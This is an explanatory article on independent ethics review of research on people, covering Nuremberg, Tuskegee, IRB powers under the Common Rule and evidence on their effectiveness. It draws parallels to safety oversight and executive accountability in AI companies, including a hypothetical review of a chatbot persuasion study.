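# Independent Oversight of Research on People and Executive Accountability for AI Safety

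## What is independent oversight, and why is it required for research on people?

Independent oversight means that someone other than the person proposing an activity decides whether it may go ahead. In medical and behavioural research, a committee makes that decision. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB), most other countries call it a research ethics committee, and in many countries a researcher may not begin a study on people without its approval. Companies that build artificial intelligence have set up bodies and roles that look similar, including ethics boards, safety committees and executives in charge of risk. How closely these resemble research ethics committees depends on what they can find out and what they can stop.

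Both arrangements address the same problem. The person who wants to go ahead usually knows the project best but also has the most to gain from it, and can judge it badly without being dishonest. A chief executive with a launch date is in much the same position as a researcher who wants to run a study. In *Report on Charge III*, part of a 1973 federal inquiry into American research practice, Katz, Brown and colleagues observed that scientific curiosity and excitement make it hard for investigators to take a detached view of their own studies. They added that they were not questioning anyone's integrity.

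### How prior review became compulsory

*The Nuremberg Code*, the first modern code of research ethics, left the decision to run an experiment with the experimenter and did not require a committee's approval. Its ten principles were set out in 1947 by the judges who tried German physicians for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The first principle is that subjects must consent voluntarily, knowing the purpose, method and hazards. Others limit the risk and require the scientist in charge to stop if injury or death becomes likely. Everyone who "initiates, directs or engages in the experiment" must check consent, and nobody may delegate that duty with impunity. One clause perhaps allows an experiment likely to kill or disable if the physicians also serve as subjects. The judges thus dealt with the experimenter's bias by making the experimenter answer for the outcome and, in that one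 case, share the danger.

The Code had less effect on ordinary medicine than its authority might suggest. Katz and colleagues argue that the cruelty of the camps obscured similar but smaller problems in research elsewhere, which had existed from the beginning. Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesiology at Harvard, made those problems hard to ignore in 1966, when he published 22 examples of clinical research that he considered ethically doubtful, drawn from leading institutions. Harkness, Lederer and Wikler recount in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research* that one leading journal had rejected an earlier version, that colleagues attacked him for airing the matter in public, and that he left out the investigators' names to spare them prosecution.

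They also credit the paper with playing a significant part in the creation of federal rules, which Beecher did not welcome. He doubted that patients could give fully informed consent, and he did not favour review committees. He thought the best protection was a conscientious and compassionate investigator. His view has some merit, because an investigator sees the patient every day and can stop when something goes wrong, whereas a committee reads a document.

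The Tuskegee syphilis study is the hardest case for Beecher's view. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing untreated syphilis in men in Macon County, Alabama. It enrolled 600 Black men, 399 of whom had syphilis, according to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. Researchers told the men that they were being treated for "bad blood" and gave them free examinations, meals and burial insurance. Brandt (1978), in *Racism and Research*, found from the doctors' letters in the National Archives that they had planned a six-month study. The men came only when the doctors offered treatment, so the doctors gave them an ineffective mercury ointment and presented a painful diagnostic spinal tap as a special therapy. When the army drafted some of the men in 1941 and told them to start treatment, the Service sent the draft board a list of 256 men to exempt from treatment.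 The researchers did not offer the men penicillin even after it became the treatment of choice in the 1940s. By Brandt's count, at least 28 men, and perhaps more than 100, died directly of syphilis.

None of this was secret within medicine. The researchers published findings every four to six years from 1936 on, and no significant protest followed. In a 1972 Associated Press story, reprinted in WUSF's *50th anniversary* (2022), one official said that apparently nobody had made a conscious effort to halt the programme. John Heller, the physician who had recruited the uninfected comparison group, told reporters that year that the study was "perfectly ethical". Relying on an investigator's conscience could not protect the participants when the investigator saw nothing wrong with the study.

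Review committees already existed while the Tuskegee study ran. The National Institutes of Health had required committee approval for research at its own hospital since 1953. In 1966 the Surgeon General extended prior review to outside research that the Public Health Service paid for, and in 1967 the Service extended it to its own research. But the Service did not require anyone to review its own studies once they were under way. A committee first considered Tuskegee in February 1969, and Katz and colleagues found that it did so only because the investigators asked. One doctor argued for stopping the study and treating the men, but the committee favoured continuing. The next year an official of the Service's venereal disease branch wrote that nothing learned from the study would prevent, find or cure a single case of infectious syphilis, but still recommended continuing it. The study ended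 in November 1972, four months after the press reports.

Congress responded with the National Research Act, *Public Law 93-348* (1974), which required any institution applying for a federal health grant or contract for research on people to show that it had set up an institutional review board to protect the rights of the people studied. Katz and colleagues had asked for a permanent national board, independent of the health department, arguing that a department that conducts and pays for research could not regulate it dispassionately. Congress instead created a temporary commission of eleven members, five of them researchers. The department had to publish and respond to the commission's recommendations but could decline them. The power to hold up a study therefore stayed with local boards and depended on federal funding. Under a later statute, *42 U.S.C. § 289a–1*, the department may not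 fund a study that needs a board's review unless a majority of the reviewing members recommend approval. A regulation, the Common Rule, sets out the boards' powers in detail.

Other countries were also moving toward independent review. In Germany, an ethics commission was working on a trial basis at the University of Ulm before October 1972, according to *50 years of the first ethics commission in Germany*. The commission's guidelines kept part of the older approach, under which researchers should not propose an experiment unless they would submit themselves and their own relatives to it. The World Medical Association, an international body of physicians, had adopted its own code at Helsinki in 1964 and later added committee review. Under the revised *Declaration of Helsinki* (1975), researchers should send each protocol, the written plan of a study, to an independent committee for "consideration,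 comment and guidance". That wording gives the committee no power to refuse a study. A medically qualified person remains responsible for the subject throughout. The Association's only means of enforcement was to ask journals not to accept reports of experiments that broke its principles.

### The Belmont principles

Committees also needed common criteria for their decisions. Katz and colleagues had complained that the existing standards were so general that each committee had to work out its own answers, without access to those of other committees. The commission that Congress created tried to supply common criteria in *The Belmont Report*, published in April 1979. The report is based on three principles, each tied to a practical requirement.

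| Principle | Meaning | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Treat people as able to decide for themselves, and protect those who are less able to | Informed consent: adequate information, real comprehension, a free choice |
| Beneficence | Do no harm; make possible benefits as large and possible harms as small as the work allows | A systematic weighing of risks against benefits |
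| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Fair selection of subjects |

The third principle draws most on the Tuskegee study, in which, the commissioners noted, researchers used disadvantaged rural Black men to study a disease by no means confined to them. The commissioners acknowledged that the principles do not settle every case. For example, respect for persons seems to require both that prisoners be free to volunteer for research and that someone protect them from the pressures of prison life that might push them into it, so a board has to decide how to balance the two.

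The commissioners also defined which activities need review. They described practice as intended solely for the well-being of a particular patient or client, and research as intended to test a hypothesis and produce generalizable knowledge. Any activity with an element of research should be reviewed. Because the distinction depends on purpose rather than danger, a hazardous activity falls outside the system if nobody undertakes it to gain knowledge. The commissioners also expressly declined to set policy for social experiments, leaving that to a successor body. Both limits matter when a company with a product tries something out on people.

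### Who can dismiss whom in a company

A company has no equivalent of the grant-giving department to back a refusal. Instead, each level of the company can dismiss the one below it. Shareholders own the company and elect its board of directors, and usually only a shareholder vote can remove a director. The board supervises the business without running it day to day, and it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss that person. The chief executive hires and dismisses the other executives, usually including whoever is responsible for safety or risk.

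A board committee is a group of directors that the full board gives a particular job, such as checking the accounts or, at OpenAI and some other AI companies, overseeing safety. The board can usually take the job back. An ethics board is a body that a company chooses to create, often with outsiders as members, to advise on or decide ethical questions about its products. The company can also dissolve it unless a binding document prevents that.

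A refusal therefore stands only if the people higher up tolerate it. If a safety executive blocks a launch, the person who wanted the launch may be able to remove that executive. A committee of directors is more secure, because a chief executive cannot simply dismiss a director. Much of that security disappears if the chief executive also holds most of the shareholders' votes.

Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This form changes directors' duties more than it changes who can remove them. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders still elect the board. The public that the company promises to benefit cannot sue over how directors strike the balance, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can.

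### Oversight, accountability and the four tests

Independent oversight and executive accountability can both restrain a person who wants to go ahead. Oversight lets someone else say no beforehand, while accountability means that a named executive owns a risk and faces consequences if it is badly managed. The Nuremberg judges relied on personal accountability alone. The 1975 Declaration of Helsinki kept it and added an advisory committee.

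Oversight and accountability can't replace each other. Accountability comes after the harm, and it improves judgement only in people who think that they may be wrong and that somebody will find out. Oversight comes early enough to prevent harm, but it can weaken responsibility, because the researcher can point to the committee's approval and the committee can point to the documents it received. An arrangement with both is harder to evade, which is a reason to ask four questions of any overseer, in research or in a company. The committee that let the Tuskegee study continue in 1969 did poorly on all four.

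1. Independence: can the people who want to go ahead choose, pay or dismiss the overseer, or does the overseer share their stake? The five members in 1969 came from outside the Center for Disease Control (CDC), which by then ran the study. One, however, came from the Milbank Memorial Fund, which had paid for the men's burials. Eleven CDC staff were also in the room, by the attendance list in the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973).

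2. Information: does the overseer learn what it needs to know, early enough and from more than one side? The committee met for three hours and ten minutes. The summary of the meeting put the deaths from syphilis at seven, far below the range that Brandt drew from a paper the researchers themselves had published in 1955.

3. Authority: can the overseer stop the activity? The strongest form is a veto, a power to stop that management cannot override. Weaker powers are to delay, to require changes and to advise. The 1969 committee had only the last.

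4. Answerability: must the overseer explain its decision to someone, and does anything follow if the decision was bad? The only record of the 1969 meeting was an unofficial summary, from which Katz and colleagues could not tell on what grounds the committee had decided.

A body can do well on three of these and still be unable to protect anyone. The advisory panel that the health department appointed in August 1972 to examine the Tuskegee study is an example. Its nine members were outsiders. They had the patient files and the record of the 1969 meeting, and they interviewed people who had taken part. Brandt complained that they missed the archived letters proving the doctors had lied to the men. That left a serious gap in their history of the study, but they knew enough to judge whether it should continue. They signed a public report that gave their reasons, which allowed Brandt to criticize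 it in detail. But the panel lacked authority. In October 1972 it advised the department to stop the study, and by the CDC's account the assistant secretary for health did so a month later, but the panel could not have overruled him if he had decided otherwise.

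## What can an institutional review board stop?

An institutional review board can refuse to let a study on people begin, and no official of the researcher's institution can overrule the refusal. It can also halt a study already under way. The panel that examined the Tuskegee study in 1972 had neither power. Boards get both powers from the Common Rule, which federal departments adopted jointly in 1991 and substantially revised in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). But the rule covers only some research and limits which harms a board may consider.

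In an invented example, a university team has a federal grant to test how well a chatbot can change political opinions. It plans to pay 600 adults to spend ten minutes each discussing whether to raise the minimum wage. Half will talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and half to one instructed only to inform them. Everyone will answer a survey before the conversation, right after it and a month later. The team would rather not tell participants that the first chatbot is trying to persuade them, because people who know that may resist persuasion.

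### Does the study need review?

The team needs a board only if it is doing research on human subjects. *Protection of Human Subjects*, in the federal government's online code (eCFR), defines research much as the Belmont commissioners did, by its aim of producing generalizable knowledge. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher gathers information through interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. The chatbot study fits both definitions and is subject to the rule because of its grant.

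Small changes to the study could remove the need for board review. If the team only analysed old conversations stripped of names, the people in them would not count as subjects. Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady point out in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that trials of AI systems sometimes rely on such data and so need no board review. The rule also might not apply if the study had no federal funding, which is why many company experiments fall outside it.

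### Exempt, expedited or full review

Research under the rule can take one of three routes, and on only one of them can a board refuse.

An exempt study escapes most of the rule, including the approval criteria and usually the board itself. The exemptions cover ordinary classroom research, many surveys and interviews, taste tests and some reuse of existing data. The exemption that might fit the chatbot study is for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. Such an intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must be unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact, and the researcher must have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. Playing an online game is one of the examples in the text. The team must also meet one of three conditions on data:

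- it records the answers so that nobody can readily tell who gave them;
- disclosure could not reasonably expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation;
- a board checks the privacy arrangements in a "limited" review.

The team is measuring whether people's opinions are still changed a month after a ten-minute chat about the minimum wage. It hopes for a lasting effect, so it has to argue that the effect is not adverse. Deception is a bigger obstacle. A study that misleads people about its nature or purpose is exempt only if they agree beforehand that the researchers may keep them unaware or mislead them. The team could meet that condition by warning everyone on the sign-up page that it will not reveal the full purpose until the end. If the data also contain no names, the study could probably go ahead without any board member voting on it.

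If the team will not add the warning, the study needs review, though perhaps by only one person. In an expedited review, the board's chair, or an experienced member whom the chair picks, can examine the study alone. The study must fall into a category on the health department's published list, which includes much research on behaviour and communication. It must also pose no more than minimal risk, meaning that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Political argument is part of daily life, so a reviewer would probably allow expedited review. Someone could object that few people ordinarily argue with a tireless program built to change their minds, although that objection weakens as more people talk to chatbots. The reviewer can approve the study or require changes but cannot refuse it.

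Only the full board can reject a study. A study goes to the full board if it poses more than minimal risk, if it is not on the list, or if the single reviewer thinks the board should reject it. The chatbot study might go to the full board if the team let the chatbot invent facts or exploit what people had revealed about their health or debts.

### Who votes

A board has at least five members with varied backgrounds. They must include a scientist, a nonscientist and someone who has no personal or immediate family tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may give the board information but may take no other part in the review. The board can invite outside specialists, such as people who know how chatbots work, but they cannot vote.

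More than half of the members must attend a full review, including at least one nonscientist, and approval takes a majority of those present. On a five-member board, three people make a quorum and two can approve a study. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The member from outside the institution does not have to attend. The board's independence is therefore limited, since four of the five members may work for the university seeking the grant and the fifth may be absent. These rules do much more to exclude members with a personal stake than to offset the institution's own stake.

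### What the board must decide

The same criteria apply whether one reviewer or the full board decides, and the study must satisfy every one that is relevant.

| Criterion | What a board might ask about the chatbot study |
|---|---|
| Sound design keeps risks low | Can the team limit the chatbot to true claims? Does it need 600 people? |
| Risks are reasonable given the benefits and the expected knowledge | Participants gain little, so is the knowledge worth some distress or a false belief? |
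| The selection of participants is fair | Will the pay attract mainly people who cannot afford to say no? |
| The team will seek informed consent and document it, unless the board waives this | May the team hide the chatbot's aim? |
| The plan provides for monitoring data for safety, where appropriate | Who reads the conversations, how soon, and what would make them stop? |
| The plan protects privacy, where appropriate | Who can connect names with political views? Does the chatbot's supplier keep the conversations? |
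| People open to pressure have extra safeguards | How will the team treat adults with impaired decision-making? |

Consent would probably cause the most argument. Normally the team must explain the study's purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks, and tell people that they can leave without penalty. A board can approve leaving some of this out if the study poses minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. Where appropriate, the team must tell participants more afterwards. Even then, the team must give people the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. Most people would presumably want to know that a chatbot is going to try to change their political views. If so, the board could let the team withhold this only by waiving consent altogether, under the same conditions, which would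 be odd when people are already reading a sign-up page. A cautious board would tell the team to disclose the attempt at persuasion, even though this would weaken the experiment.

Boards also need to understand the technology. At Teachers College, Columbia University, reviewers ask researchers to identify any AI or bot and describe its contact with participants, and they may request an information sheet about it. If the college's technology staff have not already approved the product, the researcher must consult them on data security before the board can approve the study. Questions like these should reveal where the conversation data goes, but they are less likely to reveal how the chatbot will behave in its four-hundredth conversation, which the researchers may not know either.

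The most important restriction in the rule is that a board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. It may therefore weigh the distress of 600 participants, but not what could happen if a campaign used the winning script on millions of voters. Rahimzadeh and colleagues note that boards may interpret the restriction differently, but that it could limit protection against the harm that AI systems do to communities and social groups. Some scholars conclude that these boards may be the wrong bodies to oversee such trials. The restriction has a sensible purpose, since five people at a university are poorly placed to predict long-term political effects, and a board with a wider remit could suppress research because it disliked the likely findings. In this case, however, it excludes what is arguably the study's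 largest risk from review.

### When the board says no

The board can approve the study, require changes first or refuse it. Under section 46.112 of the rule, university officials may reject a study that the board has approved, perhaps because they fear bad publicity, but they may not approve a study that no board has approved. The board's refusal is therefore a veto, and a university president who wants the grant cannot revive the chatbot study. The team cannot quietly start early either, because the federal money depends on the university certifying the board's approval to the funding agency before work begins.

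The rule has gaps. It requires approval by "an IRB" but does not expressly prevent a team from taking a refused study to a different board. The head of a federal department can also waive the rule for particular research if the alternative procedures are consistent with the Belmont principles.

The duty to explain is also lopsided, which makes it easier to challenge a board for being too strict than for being careless. A board must give written reasons for refusing a study and let the researcher respond, but it does not have to give reasons for approving one. The minutes must record the votes, the grounds for any refusal or required change, and a summary of disputed issues. Federal officials can inspect the minutes, but the board has no duty to publish them.

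### After approval

Approval covers only the plan the board reviewed. If the team wants to switch to a newer AI model during the study, it must tell the board and wait for approval, unless the change is necessary to remove an immediate hazard. One reviewer can approve a minor change.

Suppose the chatbot encourages a distressed participant to harm herself. The board must have procedures to ensure that it, university officials and the funding agency promptly hear about such an unanticipated problem. The board may suspend or end its approval if the team has departed from the board's requirements or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm. It can also send someone to observe the research, but it mostly depends on the team to report trouble. If a study needed review by the full board, it gets another review at least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up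 remains. A study that qualifies for expedited review gets no further review unless the board decides otherwise.

In a clinical trial, the review board may be unable to see harm even when everyone reports honestly, because the harm shows up only when someone compares the treatment groups. A data and safety monitoring board, a small group of outside specialists that usually includes clinicians and a statistician, makes that comparison. Its members see the results for each group while the researchers and patients still don't know who is getting which treatment. They normally agree on statistical limits in advance. They can recommend stopping the trial if harm in one group crosses a limit, or if the benefit becomes so clear that withholding the treatment is hard to defend.

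In 2002, a monitoring board recommended stopping part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial programme. That part was testing combined hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women. After about five years, breast cancers had crossed the agreed limit and the harms appeared to outweigh the benefits. The National Institutes of Health, which was funding the trial, followed the recommendation and stopped that part.

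A monitoring board has better information than a review board but less authority, because the trial's sponsor decides whether to follow its advice. If the sponsor refuses, a review board that learns of the recommendation can still suspend the trial. The Common Rule does not require every study to have a monitoring board. For the chatbot study, having a researcher read the first fifty conversations before the rest went ahead would probably be enough.

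### Other rules and other boards

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules for trials of drugs, medical devices and other products that it regulates. These rules apply regardless of who funds the trial, so a drug company cannot avoid review by paying for its own. A federally funded trial of such a product may have to satisfy both sets of rules. Congress told the health department to harmonize the two sets as far as possible, and *Protection of Human Subjects and Institutional Review Boards* (2022) proposed changes to the FDA's rules to do so. The Congressional Research Service reported that the agency had not finalized these changes by April 2026. A chatbot might be a medical product if its maker offered it as a treatment for depression, but one that argues about the minimum wage is not.

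When several American institutions collaborate on a study under the Common Rule, they must rely on one board unless a law requires more than one review or the funding agency decides that a single board is unsuitable. The agency chooses the board or accepts one that the lead institution proposes. Each institution remains responsible for protecting participants, and its officials can still decline to take part. Using one board prevents conflicting demands over consent forms, but it also means that no second board will catch a problem the first one overlooks.

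That single board may be a commercial one, also called an independent IRB, which charges universities, hospitals and companies fees to review their studies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2023 that commercial boards' share of reviews of experimental drug research had risen from about a quarter in 2012 to about half in 2021. These boards have the same powers as a university's board, and a university that uses one must document which duties each side will carry out. Commercial boards don't have to please colleagues, but a customer who dislikes their decisions can take later studies elsewhere. A university's board has a similar problem, because the university that appoints it also receives the research grants.

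Outside the United States, committees get their legal powers from national law, which the Declaration of Helsinki has often influenced. The 1975 version gave them only an advisory role. Later revisions required their approval before research could start, and the World Medical Association strengthened their position again in October 2024. Under the 2024 text, a committee must have the independence and authority to resist undue influence from researchers and sponsors. It must also have enough resources, include at least one member of the general public, and have the right to withdraw approval and suspend ongoing research. The Declaration covers medical research and is not itself law, so it would add little protection for the people in the chatbot study.

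### What has changed since 2025

The boards still have the same formal powers, and the provisions described above were still in the federal code in June 2026. However, federal support for the boards and federal supervision of them have changed.

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the health department, interprets the rule and can investigate institutions that break it. An advisory committee of outside experts used to help, and Teachers College still organizes its guidance on AI research around questions the committee considered in 2022. The department terminated the committee effective March 31, 2025, according to OHRP's *SACHRP Committee*. In July the department dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, after six months in the job. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had been trying to find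 out whether parts of the 2017 revision worked. Klote doubted there was good evidence for relying on a single board or for requiring consent forms to open with key information, and she had arranged funding to study such provisions.

The number of remaining staff is less certain. An unsigned summary by Puresource News puts it at ten, against the minimum of 42 that advisers recommended when the office opened in 2000. The summary also quotes a department spokeswoman who called the office "fully engaged and capable". Enforcement was already rare, according to Steinbrook (2025), a physician at the advocacy group Public Citizen. An office of ten would struggle to carry out large investigations often. After a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute died by suicide, the office found failures in how the institute's board reviewed research. In a news report reposted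 by the Center for Genetics and Society, the former head of compliance estimated that this investigation took 60–70% of her team's time.

The office has also been narrowing the federalwide assurance, an institution's written promise to follow the rule. The form used to include a box that an institution could tick to extend the rule voluntarily to research without federal support. In June 2025 the office announced that it would remove the box, according to Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (2026). An unofficial successor to the advisory committee considered how to oversee such research after the change. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) explained that the office was revising the form to reduce the burden on institutions and to clarify that the regulations apply to research that the health department conducts or supports. A university can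 still send every study to its board under its own policy. But if a private foundation paid for the chatbot study, federal officials would have less basis for enforcing the board's decision.

The department is planning to revise the Common Rule. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, reported in September that the department had listed a deregulatory revision on the federal government's public agenda of upcoming rules. In October, butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid (2026), in *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards*, wrote that the plan would loosen the standards for consent and undue influence and create more exemptions. Both accounts come from opponents of the plan, and the details could change before any final rule. New exemptions would probably affect the boards most directly, because they would remove whole categories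 of research from the studies a board can refuse.

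## Do institutional review boards protect people?

Nobody knows how much harm institutional review boards prevent. Some boards have approved studies that they should have refused, and federal inspectors visit few boards in any year. But these failures are little help in estimating how many dangerous studies boards stop, or how many are never proposed because researchers expect a board to object.

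### An undercover test

In 2008, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) invented a medical device, a company to make it and a researcher to test it. Surgeons would supposedly place the device in women's bodies after an operation to help them heal, and it matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent the study plan to three commercial review boards, and Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*.

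One board asked for the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned, and a second asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. The investigators could not fake either. A member of the second board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Members of the third board thought the device "probably very safe" and approved the study unanimously, after asking for a consent form that a fifth-grader could read. The investigators had told this board that the FDA had already cleared the device, and nobody there checked the agency's public database, which had no record of it. ProPublica identified the third board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company that stopped reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products and later closed.

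Three boards are too few to estimate how often commercial boards fail, and the investigators picked ones that required little initial paperwork. But all three had the same legal power to refuse, and none questioned the researcher's forged medical licence. The difference between them was whether they asked for evidence or took the company's word.

The investigators also set up a fake board, with a mailbox for an office and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!". The health department registered it through an online form. A real company then asked the board to approve a new site for an ongoing trial of invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The department also accepted a written promise to follow federal rules from the fake company, which named the fake board as its reviewer. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 such promises a month. Officials told Kutz they did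 not check whether the information was true, and that checking would not be worthwhile even with more staff.

### What federal inspectors check

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) covers the inspection of about 2,300 American boards by two agencies, the FDA and OHRP.

| Fiscal years 2010–2021 | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599 | 88 |
| Share inspected in an average year | About 13% of organizations with boards | Less than 1% |
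| Inspections that found violations | 4% (only those serious enough for official action) | 42% (any violation by the board) |
| Restrictions imposed after inspections | On eight boards | None |

The agencies' violation rates are not comparable, because OHRP counts lesser violations and looks at more of each institution's work. The FDA most often faulted boards for poor minutes and missing written procedures. Some of OHRP's findings related more directly to participants' safety, such as consent forms that did not explain the risks. A board could pass either inspection and still be bad at spotting danger.

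Neither agency had examined whether boards protect people, although in 1998 the department's inspector general had suggested working on performance measures. GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together to find a way to examine this. The agencies held a series of meetings in 2023 and 2024, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented on that basis, but the agencies adopted no new measure.

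In 2024 the FDA found that commercial boards, which review about half of the research it regulates, made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each commercial board at least every five years. The health department reported in December 2025 that staff cuts would slow OHRP's work on how it chooses boards to inspect.

### What researchers have measured

Academic studies of the boards have mostly measured things that are easy to count. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of American boards. They described who sat on the boards, how long reviews took, what reviews cost and how differently boards treated the same research proposal, but almost none tried to measure how much harm the boards prevented.

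A wider search produced much the same result. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) collected 198 studies from several countries, published between 1979 and 2014. About three-quarters assessed administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either in a measurable way. None of the 198 studies was a controlled trial of ethics review.

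*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues observed 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews. In half of the reviews, they did not compare risks with benefits, a comparison the Common Rule requires before approval. When a study posed more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address how to reduce it. Members may have considered these points before the meeting, so they did not necessarily neglect them. But the pattern suggests that boards put much of their effort into the consent form, perhaps because it is easy to correct.

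The tools used to rate review boards have a similar bias. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reported on an analysis of ten such tools. The tools mainly measured structure and process, and generally did not measure what happened to participants.

Recent reviews have found little evidence on newer arrangements either. According to *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* (2026), there is too little data to compare the single board that most collaborative studies must now use with several local boards. *Human Research Protections during Emergencies* (2026) reports that research on the boards that convene rapidly during disasters and epidemics is limited and inconsistent.

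### Two deaths in approved studies

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified virus carrying a gene meant to correct an inherited disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia. He had a mild form, which he controlled with diet and drugs. The trial was designed to test safety, and he could expect no medical benefit from it. The university's review board, the FDA and a national committee on gene research had all reviewed the plan.

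Much of what went wrong happened after approval. FDA inspectors found that earlier participants had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have paused the trial and told the agency. Gelsinger's ammonia level was above the trial's limit shortly before the infusion. The consent form he signed did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. James Wilson, who headed the university's gene therapy institute, held a stake in a company that could profit from the work.

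The FDA halted the institute's trials in January 2000, and Sibbald reported in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* that the university stopped using human subjects in its genetic research. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital each agreed to pay the government just over $500,000 to settle civil claims, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his research on people until 2010. A more careful board might have caught the omission from the consent form, but it could not have acted on liver reactions that nobody reported to it.

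The board in the Ellen Roche case could have found the danger before it approved the study. Roche, a healthy laboratory technician, died in 2001 after she became the third volunteer to inhale a chemical called hexamethonium in a Johns Hopkins study of how deep breaths relax the airways. OHRP (2001) found that neither the researchers nor the board had obtained published reports linking the chemical to lung damage, which a routine database search would have turned up. The FDA had never approved it for inhalation. The supplier's label restricted it to laboratory use, but the consent form called it a "medication". The first volunteer to inhale it had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days. The researchers did not promptly report this, and they gave the chemical to others before the symptoms cleared.

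The board had not reviewed the study at a full meeting, although the rules required it to. This was normal at Hopkins, where members discussed few new studies individually at meetings. The medical school's boards had not yet produced minutes for 18 of the last 21 meetings. OHRP thought the school had too few boards for the amount of research it did. It had told Hopkins the previous October that repeat reviews of ongoing studies must be substantive, and it found in July that they still were not.

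On July 19, OHRP suspended almost all federally supported research on people at Hopkins. The order affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. OHRP lifted the order three days later, after Hopkins proposed another board and training for all members. The suspension plainly got the university to act, but three days was far too short to see whether reviews had improved.

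### The case against the boards

Some critics conclude from this record that the boards do more harm than good. Simon Whitney, a physician, argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that delays from review cause deaths. One of his examples is ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of heart attack treatments, which recruited patients slowly in the United States because boards there demanded detailed consent forms. If a treatment would save 2,000 lives a year and review delays its use by six months, about 1,000 people die who could have lived. Boards hear about participants who die in studies but never about these patients, which gives them a reason to be too cautious.

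The argument depends on how often a delay in review delays treatment. Researchers can do other work while they wait, and doctors may take years to adopt a new treatment anyway. Silberman and Kahn (2011) reviewed the evidence that boards burden research and found it persuasive only when several local boards reviewed the same study. The single-board requirement was supposed to fix that problem.

Review can also obstruct work that poses little danger. In a project led by Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins, intensive care units in Michigan adopted a checklist of simple precautions, such as washing hands before inserting a catheter, and bloodstream infections fell sharply. In 2007 OHRP decided that the project should have had a board's review because collecting the results to learn whether the precautions worked was research. Using the precautions without studying them would not have required a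 board's permission. OHRP let the work continue a few months later.

In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), the historian Zachary Schrag argues that officials extended rules written for medicine to interviews and other social research, with little evidence that such research was hurting anyone. The law professor Carl Schneider goes further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) and wants to abolish the system, partly because nobody has shown that it does more good than harm. He also argues that a board acts as a censor when it decides in advance what a researcher may ask a consenting adult, and that it is a worse censor than a court because it need not follow precedent or publish its reasons.

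IFP, an American think tank, proposes keeping the boards but letting academic researchers choose among accredited ones, so that slow or inconsistent boards lose business. Boards that see hundreds of similar trials probably review them faster and more consistently. But the fake board in the GAO test attracted six companies with little more than a website and a promise of speed, so competition would help participants only if accreditors could detect careless boards.

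### What defenders reply

Defenders of the boards reply to Schneider that a researcher who expects awkward questions may drop a dangerous procedure or abandon a study before submitting it. This effect is plausible, but the usual statistics would miss it. A count of final refusals could even have missed the successes of the two boards that objected to the GAO investigators' plan, because the investigators withdrew it from both.

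Another reply is that people will not volunteer for research they do not trust. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials*, a 2025 review of research on trials built into ordinary care, reports that American patients disliked being in research without their knowledge, even when the risk was low. It also reports that health-system leaders complained that ethics review delays or discourages low-risk research. The patients' discomfort is a good argument for telling people they are in a study, but it is weaker evidence for boards, since a researcher could tell them without a board.

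The record before 1974 is the best evidence for defenders of review boards. It includes the Tuskegee study. In a review of Whitney's book, the blog Astral Codex Ten also recalls that Chester Southam injected patients with cancer cells and that researchers at Willowbrook deliberately gave disabled children hepatitis. White (2020) argues in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* that the scarcity of recent examples shows that regulation has made harm less likely.

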